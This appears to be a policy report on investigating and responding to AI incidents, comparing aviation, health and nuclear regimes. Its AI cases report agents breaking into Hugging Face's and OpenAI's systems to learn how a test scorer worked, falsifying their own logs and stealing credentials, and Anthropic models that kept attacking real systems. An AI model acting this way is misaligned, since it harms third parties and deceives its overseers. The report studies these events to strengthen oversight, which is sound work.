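In 1999 the US vaccine-reporting system produced a useful signal from very few reports. Regulators had licensed the RotaShield vaccine in August 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 infants given the vaccine and 1 of 4,633 not given it had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but it gave officials a reason to watch for the condition.

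By early July 1999 the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in infants given the rotavirus vaccine. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by then, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by chance alone. Although the number of reports was no higher than that, the system receives reports of only some cases, and these showed a pattern. Most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination, usually after their first dose.

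The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month without waiting for proof, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Publicity brought in more reports, and by the end of the year the system held nearly 100 confirmed cases, but the increase was little help in estimating the size of the risk.

Murphy and colleagues (2001) measured the risk by comparing 429 infants who had developed the obstruction with 1,763 who had not. They found the obstruction was about 22 times as likely 3 to 14 days after the first dose as without the vaccine. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

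The officials had some advantages that an AI regulator may lack. Doctors could diagnose this obstruction reliably, parents knew the vaccination date, and the manufacturer knew how many doses it had shipped. An AI fault may have no agreed name, and the model may change between reports.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a route that passed under the approach to it. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between planes and helicopters around the airport for years, as the NTSB's counts show:

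| Source of reports | Period | All reports concerning the airport | Close calls between planes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, through airlines' voluntary programmes | February 2020 – October 2024 | 16,116 | 85 |
| Controllers, voluntary | January 2011 – August 2023 | 520 | 26 |
| Controllers, mandatory | March 2013 – March 2024 | 172,518 | 90 |
| NASA's confidential system | 1988 – 2024 | Not given | 33 |

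About one in 190 of the pilots' reports described such a close call, compared with about one in 1,900 of the controllers' mandatory reports. To see the pattern, someone had to search several separate collections specifically for helicopters. The Army's near-miss system would not have helped, because it held no events from the area.

Radar provided much more evidence. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial flights made 944,179 take-offs and landings at the airport. In 15,214 cases, a plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That number overstates the danger, since pilots are allowed to pass fairly close if they have agreed to keep each other in sight. But in 85 of these cases, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

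A rate with a denominator can still be falsely reassuring. Near Reagan airport, cockpit collision-avoidance systems issued commands to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. But these systems do not give such commands to planes descending below 900 feet, so the rate left out the part of the flight where the helicopter route was most dangerous. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

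The FAA's automated system for flagging risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that includes the four months after the collision. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. According to Homendy, the reviewers judged the reports subjectively and mostly looked at whether anyone had broken a rule. They did not normally check the voluntary reports.

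There was also no standard definition of a close encounter. Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first post-accident estimates of how many there had been conflicted with later ones. The NTSB had to set up a group to work out which data existed and who had been able to see them.

Some controllers at the airport had spotted the danger without any of this analysis. After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that section of the helicopter route. They repeated the advice in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why managers had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying the term applied to movements on the ground.

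The failure was therefore only partly one of analysis. The NTSB's finding of probable cause cites both the FAA's failure to review available data regularly and its failure to act on recommendations. Analysis was also only part of the failure in the case of General Motors' ignition switch. Both cases are a reason for an AI regulator to name an official who must respond to each signal in writing by a fixed date, even if the decision is not to act.

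The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of them. It also wants the FAA to tell everyone involved in a close call promptly, while the data still exist. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

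## Preserving evidence and investigating serious incidents

An incident report records that something happened, but establishing why takes an investigation, which can overturn the first explanation. When Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models on 30 July 2026, it called them closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment. Its researchers had re-run one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its break-in, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly continued attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims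 in July about what the models believed.

### How aviation investigates accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. The investigators' only objective is to prevent future accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame should be separate. They send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year.

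Much of the evidence comes from two recorders on the aircraft, one that stores measurements such as speed and altitude and another that captures sound in the cockpit. Pilots tolerate the microphone partly because the law restricts what happens to the recording. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may publish a transcript of the relevant parts but not the audio.

A recorder helps investigators only if it keeps the evidence until they can retrieve it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Everyone survived. Nobody switched off the voice recorder after landing, and because it kept only the last two hours of sound, it recorded over the accident. Congress voted that year to require recorders that keep 25 hours.

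The NTSB has about 400 staff, too few to include experts on every aircraft, so it gets help from outside experts through its "party system". It invites organisations with technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to help collect and check the facts. The FAA takes part by law. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and they don't help write the analysis or decide the probable cause, though they can submit their own conclusions. The system lets companies influence an investigation into themselves, but their interests often conflict, so each has a reason to point out what the others omit.

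Parties also have to leave public statements about the investigation to the NTSB. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published its own account, which blamed the driver. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw.

The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. The US transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal. Some refusals are reasonable. The NTSB wanted airlines to stop letting infants travel on a parent's lap, but in 2005 the FAA decided not to require separate seats. It reasoned that the cost of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive instead, which is more dangerous.

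The same system has investigated a death involving AI. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's oversight. Prosecutors, working separately, charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

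Richards and colleagues note that Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, in a 2022 study of the published accounts of this crash. Most AI incidents have no official investigation that a similar study could use.

### England's attempt to copy aviation in health care

In 2017 England set up a national organization to investigate health care incidents and hired the head of Britain's air accident investigators to run it. In October 2023 it became an independent body with legal powers, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). Its investigators can enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions, but they don't assign blame.

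The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) must keep witnesses' accounts confidential. It may disclose them only in limited circumstances, such as when there is a serious and continuing risk to patients. Anyone else seeking access, including a coroner investigating a death, must persuade the High Court to order disclosure. Patients' groups objected that families might never learn what staff had said about a relative's death. Families can still get the medical records, and hospitals must still tell patients when care has harmed them.

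The original plan was for up to 30 investigations a year, in a health service that recorded about two million safety incidents annually. HSSIB therefore looks for problems that many hospitals share. Organisations that receive its recommendations must reply in writing, but it can neither make them act nor fund the changes.

There is little evidence about how much safer HSSIB has made patients. In a 2025 review for the government, Penny Dash concluded that England had devoted considerable resources to patient safety but seen relatively small improvements. Her conclusion covered the whole system, in which many bodies issue recommendations, not just HSSIB. Dash recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, and the government agreed. The merger might reduce duplication, but witnesses may be less candid if the investigator belongs to a body that can penalise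 their employer.

### What an AI investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts aviation's methods to AI and sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent had. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did.

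One incident can have causes in all three groups. The table applies them to the invented home-care agency whose scheduling agent cancelled nurses' visits.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | An update changed how the agent matched patients' records | Documentation of the update, and access to both versions of the agent |
| Contextual factor | Two patients shared an address, and the agent could cancel visits without approval | The patient records it saw, and a list of its tools and permissions |
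| Cognitive error | The agent took the two patients for one person | Activity logs, including the agent's written reasoning |

Sorting causes this way also shows who can fix each one. The app's supplier can repair the matching. Without waiting for that repair, the agency can require a manager to approve cancellations.

An initial report can't include all this evidence, so Ezell and colleagues distinguish what companies should put in the report from what they should keep and give investigators on request. Much of the evidence they should keep is sensitive, such as an agent's browsing history. Different companies may also hold different parts of it, since a deployer can know which permissions an agent had without knowing how the developer trained it.

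Investigators need access to the system as well as its logs because a model's written reasoning may not explain its behaviour. When Mythos 5 talked of being in a simulation, Anthropic's researchers had to run it again with different evidence to test whether that explained what it did. Even with full access, a cause can be hard to find. After an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

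The three groups leave out the people around the agent. Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, has separate levels for supervision and the organisation. Investigations of AI incidents need both levels too. An agent's logs can't show what OpenAI's on-call staff knew when they let the hacking test continue in June, or who had the authority to stop it. To find that out, investigators need interviews, internal messages and approval records.

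### How long to keep the evidence

Under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which start to apply in December 2027, providers and deployers will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, a provider will also have to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. California's SB 53 sets no retention period for logs.

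Six months is probably too short a time to keep test records. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of transcripts that its July search had missed. A company that deleted its test logs after six months would have lost this evidence before anyone looked at it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, so a large developer can evidently keep many internal records. That search found no other case as severe.

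The quality of the logs matters as much as their age. The transcripts OpenAI gave outside investigators after the July breach had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsified entries they noticed were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. A developer should therefore record the time of every action and copy logs, as the agent works, to storage the agent can't reach.

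Logs of ordinary use raise a privacy problem because they contain users' conversations. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law here is less developed than the technology. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. European data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

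Legislators could set separate rules for test and training records and for users' conversations. Developers could keep the test and training records for several years, since these contain few private conversations. They could delete users' conversations on a normal schedule, but as soon as they learned of a possible incident, they would have to preserve the relevant conversations, the model version, its instructions and its list of tools. The schedule should allow for users who, like many patients, take months to report a problem.

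### An investigation by invitation

After the July breach, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to investigate its agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own report, published the same day, ran to 37.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with the company on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, what they did, why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI proposed the last of these. The agreement excluded several other matters:

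- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how much of the systems the agents had compromised
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned repairs would work

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the shared software service that day, but checking this was outside the investigators' remit. The period excluded the message boards of May and the agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

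Despite these limits, the investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. Stealing the answers, the usual explanation, was a lesser motive. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. That somewhat weakens the argument that California's law required OpenAI to report the breach as a case of agents deceiving their developer.

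The investigation could not explain why OpenAI had missed the warnings. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of almost 1,200, and the investigators substantially revised their report. They could not experiment on the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5% of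 the activity in the attack.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of model use. It could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important without an explanation, and they said it had not. METR wrote that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The investigators stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't face this pressure because airlines can't decide whether the next crash is investigated.

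METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks and both sides can agree to extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much better, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily.

### Investigations that a company cannot refuse

The European Commission can investigate developers of general-purpose models without their consent. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents from them and test their models itself or through independent experts. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses access or gives misleading answers.

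In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December the Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

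The exemption for research may limit what the Act can do. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. For OpenAI, the Commission could focus on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but Sol accounted for only a small share of the activity, so most of the attack would fall outside the case.

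Even if the Commission wins that argument, it will investigate whether the companies broke the law. They will answer through lawyers, and the Commission could fine them and close the case without publishing a full explanation of what went wrong. California's lawsuit against OpenAI has the same drawback, although a trial could make internal records public. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

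| Investigator | Who sets the scope | Can it compel evidence? | Can it penalise the company? | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The NTSB | Yes | No | The NTSB, within legal limits |
| HSSIB | HSSIB | Yes | No | HSSIB, except for protected material |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Agreement with OpenAI | No | No | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |
| EU AI Office | The Commission, within the AI Act | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | The Commission, within legal limits |

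### Whether AI needs a standing investigation board

No body yet has both the power to compel evidence from AI developers and a duty to explain incidents rather than punish anyone for them. The separate investigation board that Dixon and Frase propose would have both. Doubts about the proposal mostly concern the number of cases, the shortage of experts and trade secrets.

An AI board could not investigate every incident. METR and Redwood needed three people and $400,000 worth of computing to answer seven questions about roughly a week of activity. At that rate, investigating the 80 or more losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI would cost $32 million in computing alone. But most of them were probably minor. The NTSB handles about 2,000 aviation events a year and gives most of them only a limited investigation. An AI board could likewise fully investigate a handful of cases,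 such as deaths or break-ins at other organisations, and leave errors such as a misread scan to the medical regulator.

Expertise is a harder problem, because the people who understand a frontier model best usually work for its developer. The party system partly addresses this by bringing together companies that hold different evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. If a testing contractor and a developer disagreed about who left an internet connection open, each would also have good reason to check the other's account. Rival developers could add knowledge, but a company would resist showing them its unreleased models.

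Trade secrets already limit what outsiders can publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it redacted nothing. A board could let a company argue for a redaction but make the decision itself, and state publicly when a conclusion rests on evidence the board has withheld.

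A board also has to survive changes of government. In 2022 the United States created the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose part-time members came from government and industry and could not compel evidence. It completed three reviews, the last of which found in 2024 that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into officials' email, and that the company had left an inaccurate explanation of the breach on its website for months. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies. Because the board existed under an executive order, the administration could end its work without a vote in Congress. An AI board would be harder to dismiss if a statute gave it full-time members with fixed terms, its own budget and the power to demand records.

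## Responding to an emergency

An accident investigation can take a year, but if an AI agent is breaking into other people's servers, somebody has to stop it within hours, usually before anyone knows why it started. The people who can stop it may not work for the company that noticed it, so they need a warning they can act on at once.

### Why a warning is not a report

| | Report filed for learning | Emergency warning |
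|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing the next event | Limiting an event still under way |
| Contents | Causes, versions, what people believed at the time | What is happening, how to recognise it, what to do now, whom to phone |
| Recipients | Analysts, who remove names | Anyone exposed, and anyone able to stop it |
| Staff | Specialists in office hours | A duty officer at any hour, with the authority to wake other people |

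NASA allows five working days to read a pilot's report, which is fast enough for a problem like a confusing radio call. The attack on Hugging Face needed a faster response because the AI agents behind it worked through a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Staff who handle confidential reports delete names, but an emergency message needs to include a contact's name so that the victim of an attack knows whom to phone. If the same staff handled both under one set of rules, an urgent email to a dozen companies might name an engineer who had asked for confidentiality.

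A warning also needs far less evidence than publicly blaming a developer does. Suppose ten companies would spend $500,000 in staff time replacing their passwords, which would prevent a break-in that would cost them $10 million. The warning is worth sending if it has more than a 5% chance of being right.

### Seven duties and who can carry them out

| Duty | Who usually acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
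| Detect | Developer, victim, cloud host, outside researcher | Search the records they hold |
| Contain | Developer, cloud host, deployer | Suspend or roll back a model, cut off machines, revoke credentials |
| Warn those exposed | Developer, or a computer emergency team | Contact people, but rarely make them act |
| Notify the authority | Developer or deployer | Supply the facts the law requires |
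| Coordinate | Computer emergency team or government agency | Share evidence, and sometimes give orders |
| Restore | Whoever suspended the system | Test the repair and reopen access |
| Review | Developer, investigators, regulator | Demand changes, within their powers |

Containment can destroy evidence, because switching off a machine may wipe its memory. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal published for criticism, makes preserving evidence the priority for the first six hours. That makes sense once an attack has stopped, but a victim can't wait six hours to contain one that is still under way. Sometimes responders can do both, as when OpenAI took its hijacked software service offline on 5 July and kept the storage.

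O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out five ways a developer can restrict a model that customers are already using:

- block particular users, or admit only approved ones
- limit how many requests people can send
- remove abilities, for example by filtering outputs or reducing the model's autonomy
- forbid high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser
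- shut the model down

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented cases, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the developer limits hourly requests for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers have found ways round the model's safeguards, and the developer withdraws the model completely because the attackers could also hack into approved customers' accounts.

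Withdrawing a model gets harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on either. Patients may be in danger if a hospital loses a tool without notice, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallbacks with customers in advance and include the right to suspend access in contracts. Even going back to an earlier version takes time. OpenAI needed about a day to undo the update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

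*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) made the scheme part of a broader set of defences, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has since published its own framework for AI incidents. But Hengesbaugh (2026) wrote in *Thought for the week* in October that few organisations had updated their emergency plans to cover AI.

The 2023 scheme deals with models on sale, but a developer also needs to be able to stop a model it is testing. OpenAI received the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A developer could find and stop every running copy much faster if it kept a current list of them.

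Other organisations can contain parts of an incident. A cloud host can disconnect a customer's machines, although it may not know what the machines are doing. A deployer can switch off its own tool and revoke the passwords the tool uses.

Computer emergency teams are good at spreading warnings but usually have little power over private companies. In January 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to disconnect certain Ivanti network products within about 48 hours because hackers were exploiting them. But it could only urge private companies to protect themselves.

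Coordination is fastest when one body already has authority and a way to contact everyone involved. In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) notes that the FAA closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. By contrast, Pennsylvania's governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation after the Three Mile Island accident.

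Restoring a system too early can restart the emergency, as happened when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July. A ban on restoring a model until an independent reviewer approves, one of the options O'Brien and colleagues list, would have helped.

### What nobody can recall

Governments have already suspended AI services. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In January 2025 the same authority issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose app had just disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model that month, so anyone with suitable hardware could still run the model.

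A developer cannot withdraw weights that other people have copied. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable. Restricting access is not much protection either. In 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week.

A website can delete its copy of a dangerous model, and cloud hosts can refuse to run it. Both steps slow its spread, but responders should assume that some people still have it and concentrate on protecting likely targets. If the model is good at exploiting a particular software flaw, responders urgently need to get everybody to fix that flaw. If the danger is biological, companies that make DNA to order could screen requests more strictly.

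### The nuclear notification convention

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. On 28 April workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms, and Swedish officials worked out that the contamination had come from abroad. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could send a dangerous amount of radioactivity across a border, the country responsible must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries at risk "forthwith". The convention sets no deadline in hours, but the country cannot wait to finish an investigation first. Each country names a contact point that can be reached at all times.

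The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported an accident. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, and a large 2019 study identified Russia's Mayak plant as the likely source, which Russia denied. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so the release may not have met the convention's threshold. Either way, other countries learned of it from their own instruments, as Hugging Face learned of the July attack from its own monitoring.

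The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990, helps officials explain how serious an event is. It runs from 0 to 7, and each step is roughly ten times as severe as the one before. But ratings can come late or change. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4, then raised it to 5 a week after the earthquake and to 7 after a month. The scale's manual says that it does not replace a country's own criteria for emergency action. A similar scale for AI could help the public understand how serious an incident is, but responders should be able to shut down an agent before its rating is agreed.

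### The International Health Regulations

In 2003 China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the SARS outbreak roughly three months after it began. Governments revised the International Health Regulations two years later. A country now has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and another 24 to notify the WHO if it could become an international emergency. Officials must notify the WHO if at least two of four criteria are met: the event is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade.

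The WHO can follow up news stories and other unofficial reports without waiting for a government to come forward, and the country concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019 its office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for details the next day, and Chinese officials supplied them on 3 January. The WHO learned of the cases early because it accepts unofficial reports, but it still depended on China for most of the facts.

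Countries that report a health threat honestly can suffer for it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had moved to restrict travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, five days before South Africa's report. South Africa's government complained that the restrictions punished the country for being good at detecting variants. The International Health Regulations require countries to justify restrictions that go further than the WHO's advice, but the WHO cannot fine countries that fail to do so.

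An AI developer could face the same problem. If it reports a dangerous flaw and loses customers, a competitor with the same flaw may benefit by staying quiet. Authorities can reduce this penalty by aiming precautions at the hazard rather than at the developer that reported it. After a break-in caused by a badly sealed test environment, they could tell every developer, including those that had reported nothing, to check its environments that day. Orders to suspend a model could also expire after a few days unless officials present new evidence to renew them.

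### Emergency duties under the AI laws

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that SB 53's 24-hour notice for life-threatening incidents lets the state government respond rapidly. However, under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the developer must tell "an authority" suited to the incident, which could be a local police department. The state's Office of Emergency Services might not hear about the incident for another two weeks.

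Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require actual harm, so a developer that found its agent inside a hospital's network before anyone was hurt might not have to report it. The law also doesn't let California's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to switch off a model.

The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems much clearer instructions, although its rules for these systems don't apply before December 2027. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell the deployers. A deployer that sees a risk must stop using the system and notify the provider and the authority. National authorities can order a recall if the provider doesn't act.

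The European Commission already has the power to order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, but it would normally evaluate the model and talk to its developer first. The power therefore suits a lasting danger better than an attack in progress. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have promised to restrict or withdraw a model themselves if they find its risks unacceptable.

American legislators have proposed powers that would let officials act faster. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The act would not require developers to report events during structured testing, so the secretary might never have received a report of the July breach. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*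 discusses three later proposals from California and Congress, none of which had become law by 23 November. It reasonably objects that a power to shut down models is of little use unless officials know what evidence would trigger it and have tested the procedure.

Ortega's proposal would give a government agency a 24-hour telephone line and the job of coordinating containment. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe. Any event that weakened one of those claims would have to be reported within a day, even if it harmed nobody. This rule would cover many near misses, but only for models released to the public, so it would not have applied to the research model behind most of the July attack.

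### National plans and drills

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full, mentions AI safety once, in a list of things authorities should monitor alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The plan has no emergency category for AI. The closest is cybersecurity, which the national internet regulator handles. The plan's general rules would still be useful for AI. Officials must immediately report anything that could grow into a major emergency, whatever its current grade, and the body that starts an emergency response also ends it.

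TC260, a Chinese standards committee, followed with more specific guidance in September 2025. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, says that the guidance sorts incidents into four levels and tells companies to prepare response teams, hold drills and notify regulators of significant incidents. Companies may have to suspend a service or retrain a model. The guidance mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not cover loss of control.

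The UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures in October, jointly with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The United States has a cyber incident plan from 2016, and Matthews describes a 2024 draft update in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The draft has six levels of severity, the highest of which is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives. An attack by an AI agent could fit that scale, but a chatbot giving many people dangerous medical advice would not. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies, so any government plan needs a way to reach their engineers quickly.

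Drills show whether people can follow a plan. According to CISA's announcement, the US government held its first AI security exercise with companies in June 2024, a four-hour session with more than 50 experts. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft of the information-sharing guide that CISA published in January 2025. There is little public sign of a similar government drill since.

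Private groups have done more. RAND, a research organisation, runs "Day After AGI" exercises in which players act as senior US officials advising on an AI crisis. AI companies are also preparing for a major incident, but *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes planning for the public's reaction, which takes different skills from containing an agent.

### A tabletop exercise based on July 2026

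In a tabletop exercise, people work through an emergency on paper. This one replays the week after the Hugging Face attack but adds a contact point that victims and developers can phone at any hour.

The clock starts at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, the time of the last action by the agents that Hugging Face recovered, according to its timeline as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Nobody has published when Hugging Face first saw an OpenAI server's address in its records, so the exercise assumes that this took 24 hours.

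| Hour | What happened in July | What happens in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents' last recovered action | Same |
| 2 | Hugging Face has no shared contact point to call | Hugging Face phones the contact point and lists the accounts and stolen credentials the intruder used |
| 3 | | The duty officer asks every frontier developer to keep its logs and search for those items |
| 24 | | Hugging Face finds the OpenAI address, and the officer phones OpenAI directly |
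| 30 | OpenAI has not connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI finds the stolen credentials on its agents' message board and stops the tests |
| 36 | | The companies warn the other services the agents used, and the maker of the software they exploited |
| 58–82 | Hugging Face goes public without knowing whose agents they were | Hugging Face goes public and names the source |
| 82–106 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is safe | Both companies compare their full records |
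| 142 | An alert at OpenAI shows agents attacking its internal systems | The tests have been off for more than four days |
| 154–178 | The companies match their evidence | The review is under way |

The break-in was already over, but with the contact point OpenAI would have stopped its tests almost five days sooner. This would probably have prevented the worst of what happened on 19 July, when agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI store and took control of a group of its servers. Some of those agents used keys that earlier ones had left behind, so OpenAI would also have had to clean up thoroughly after the earlier agents.

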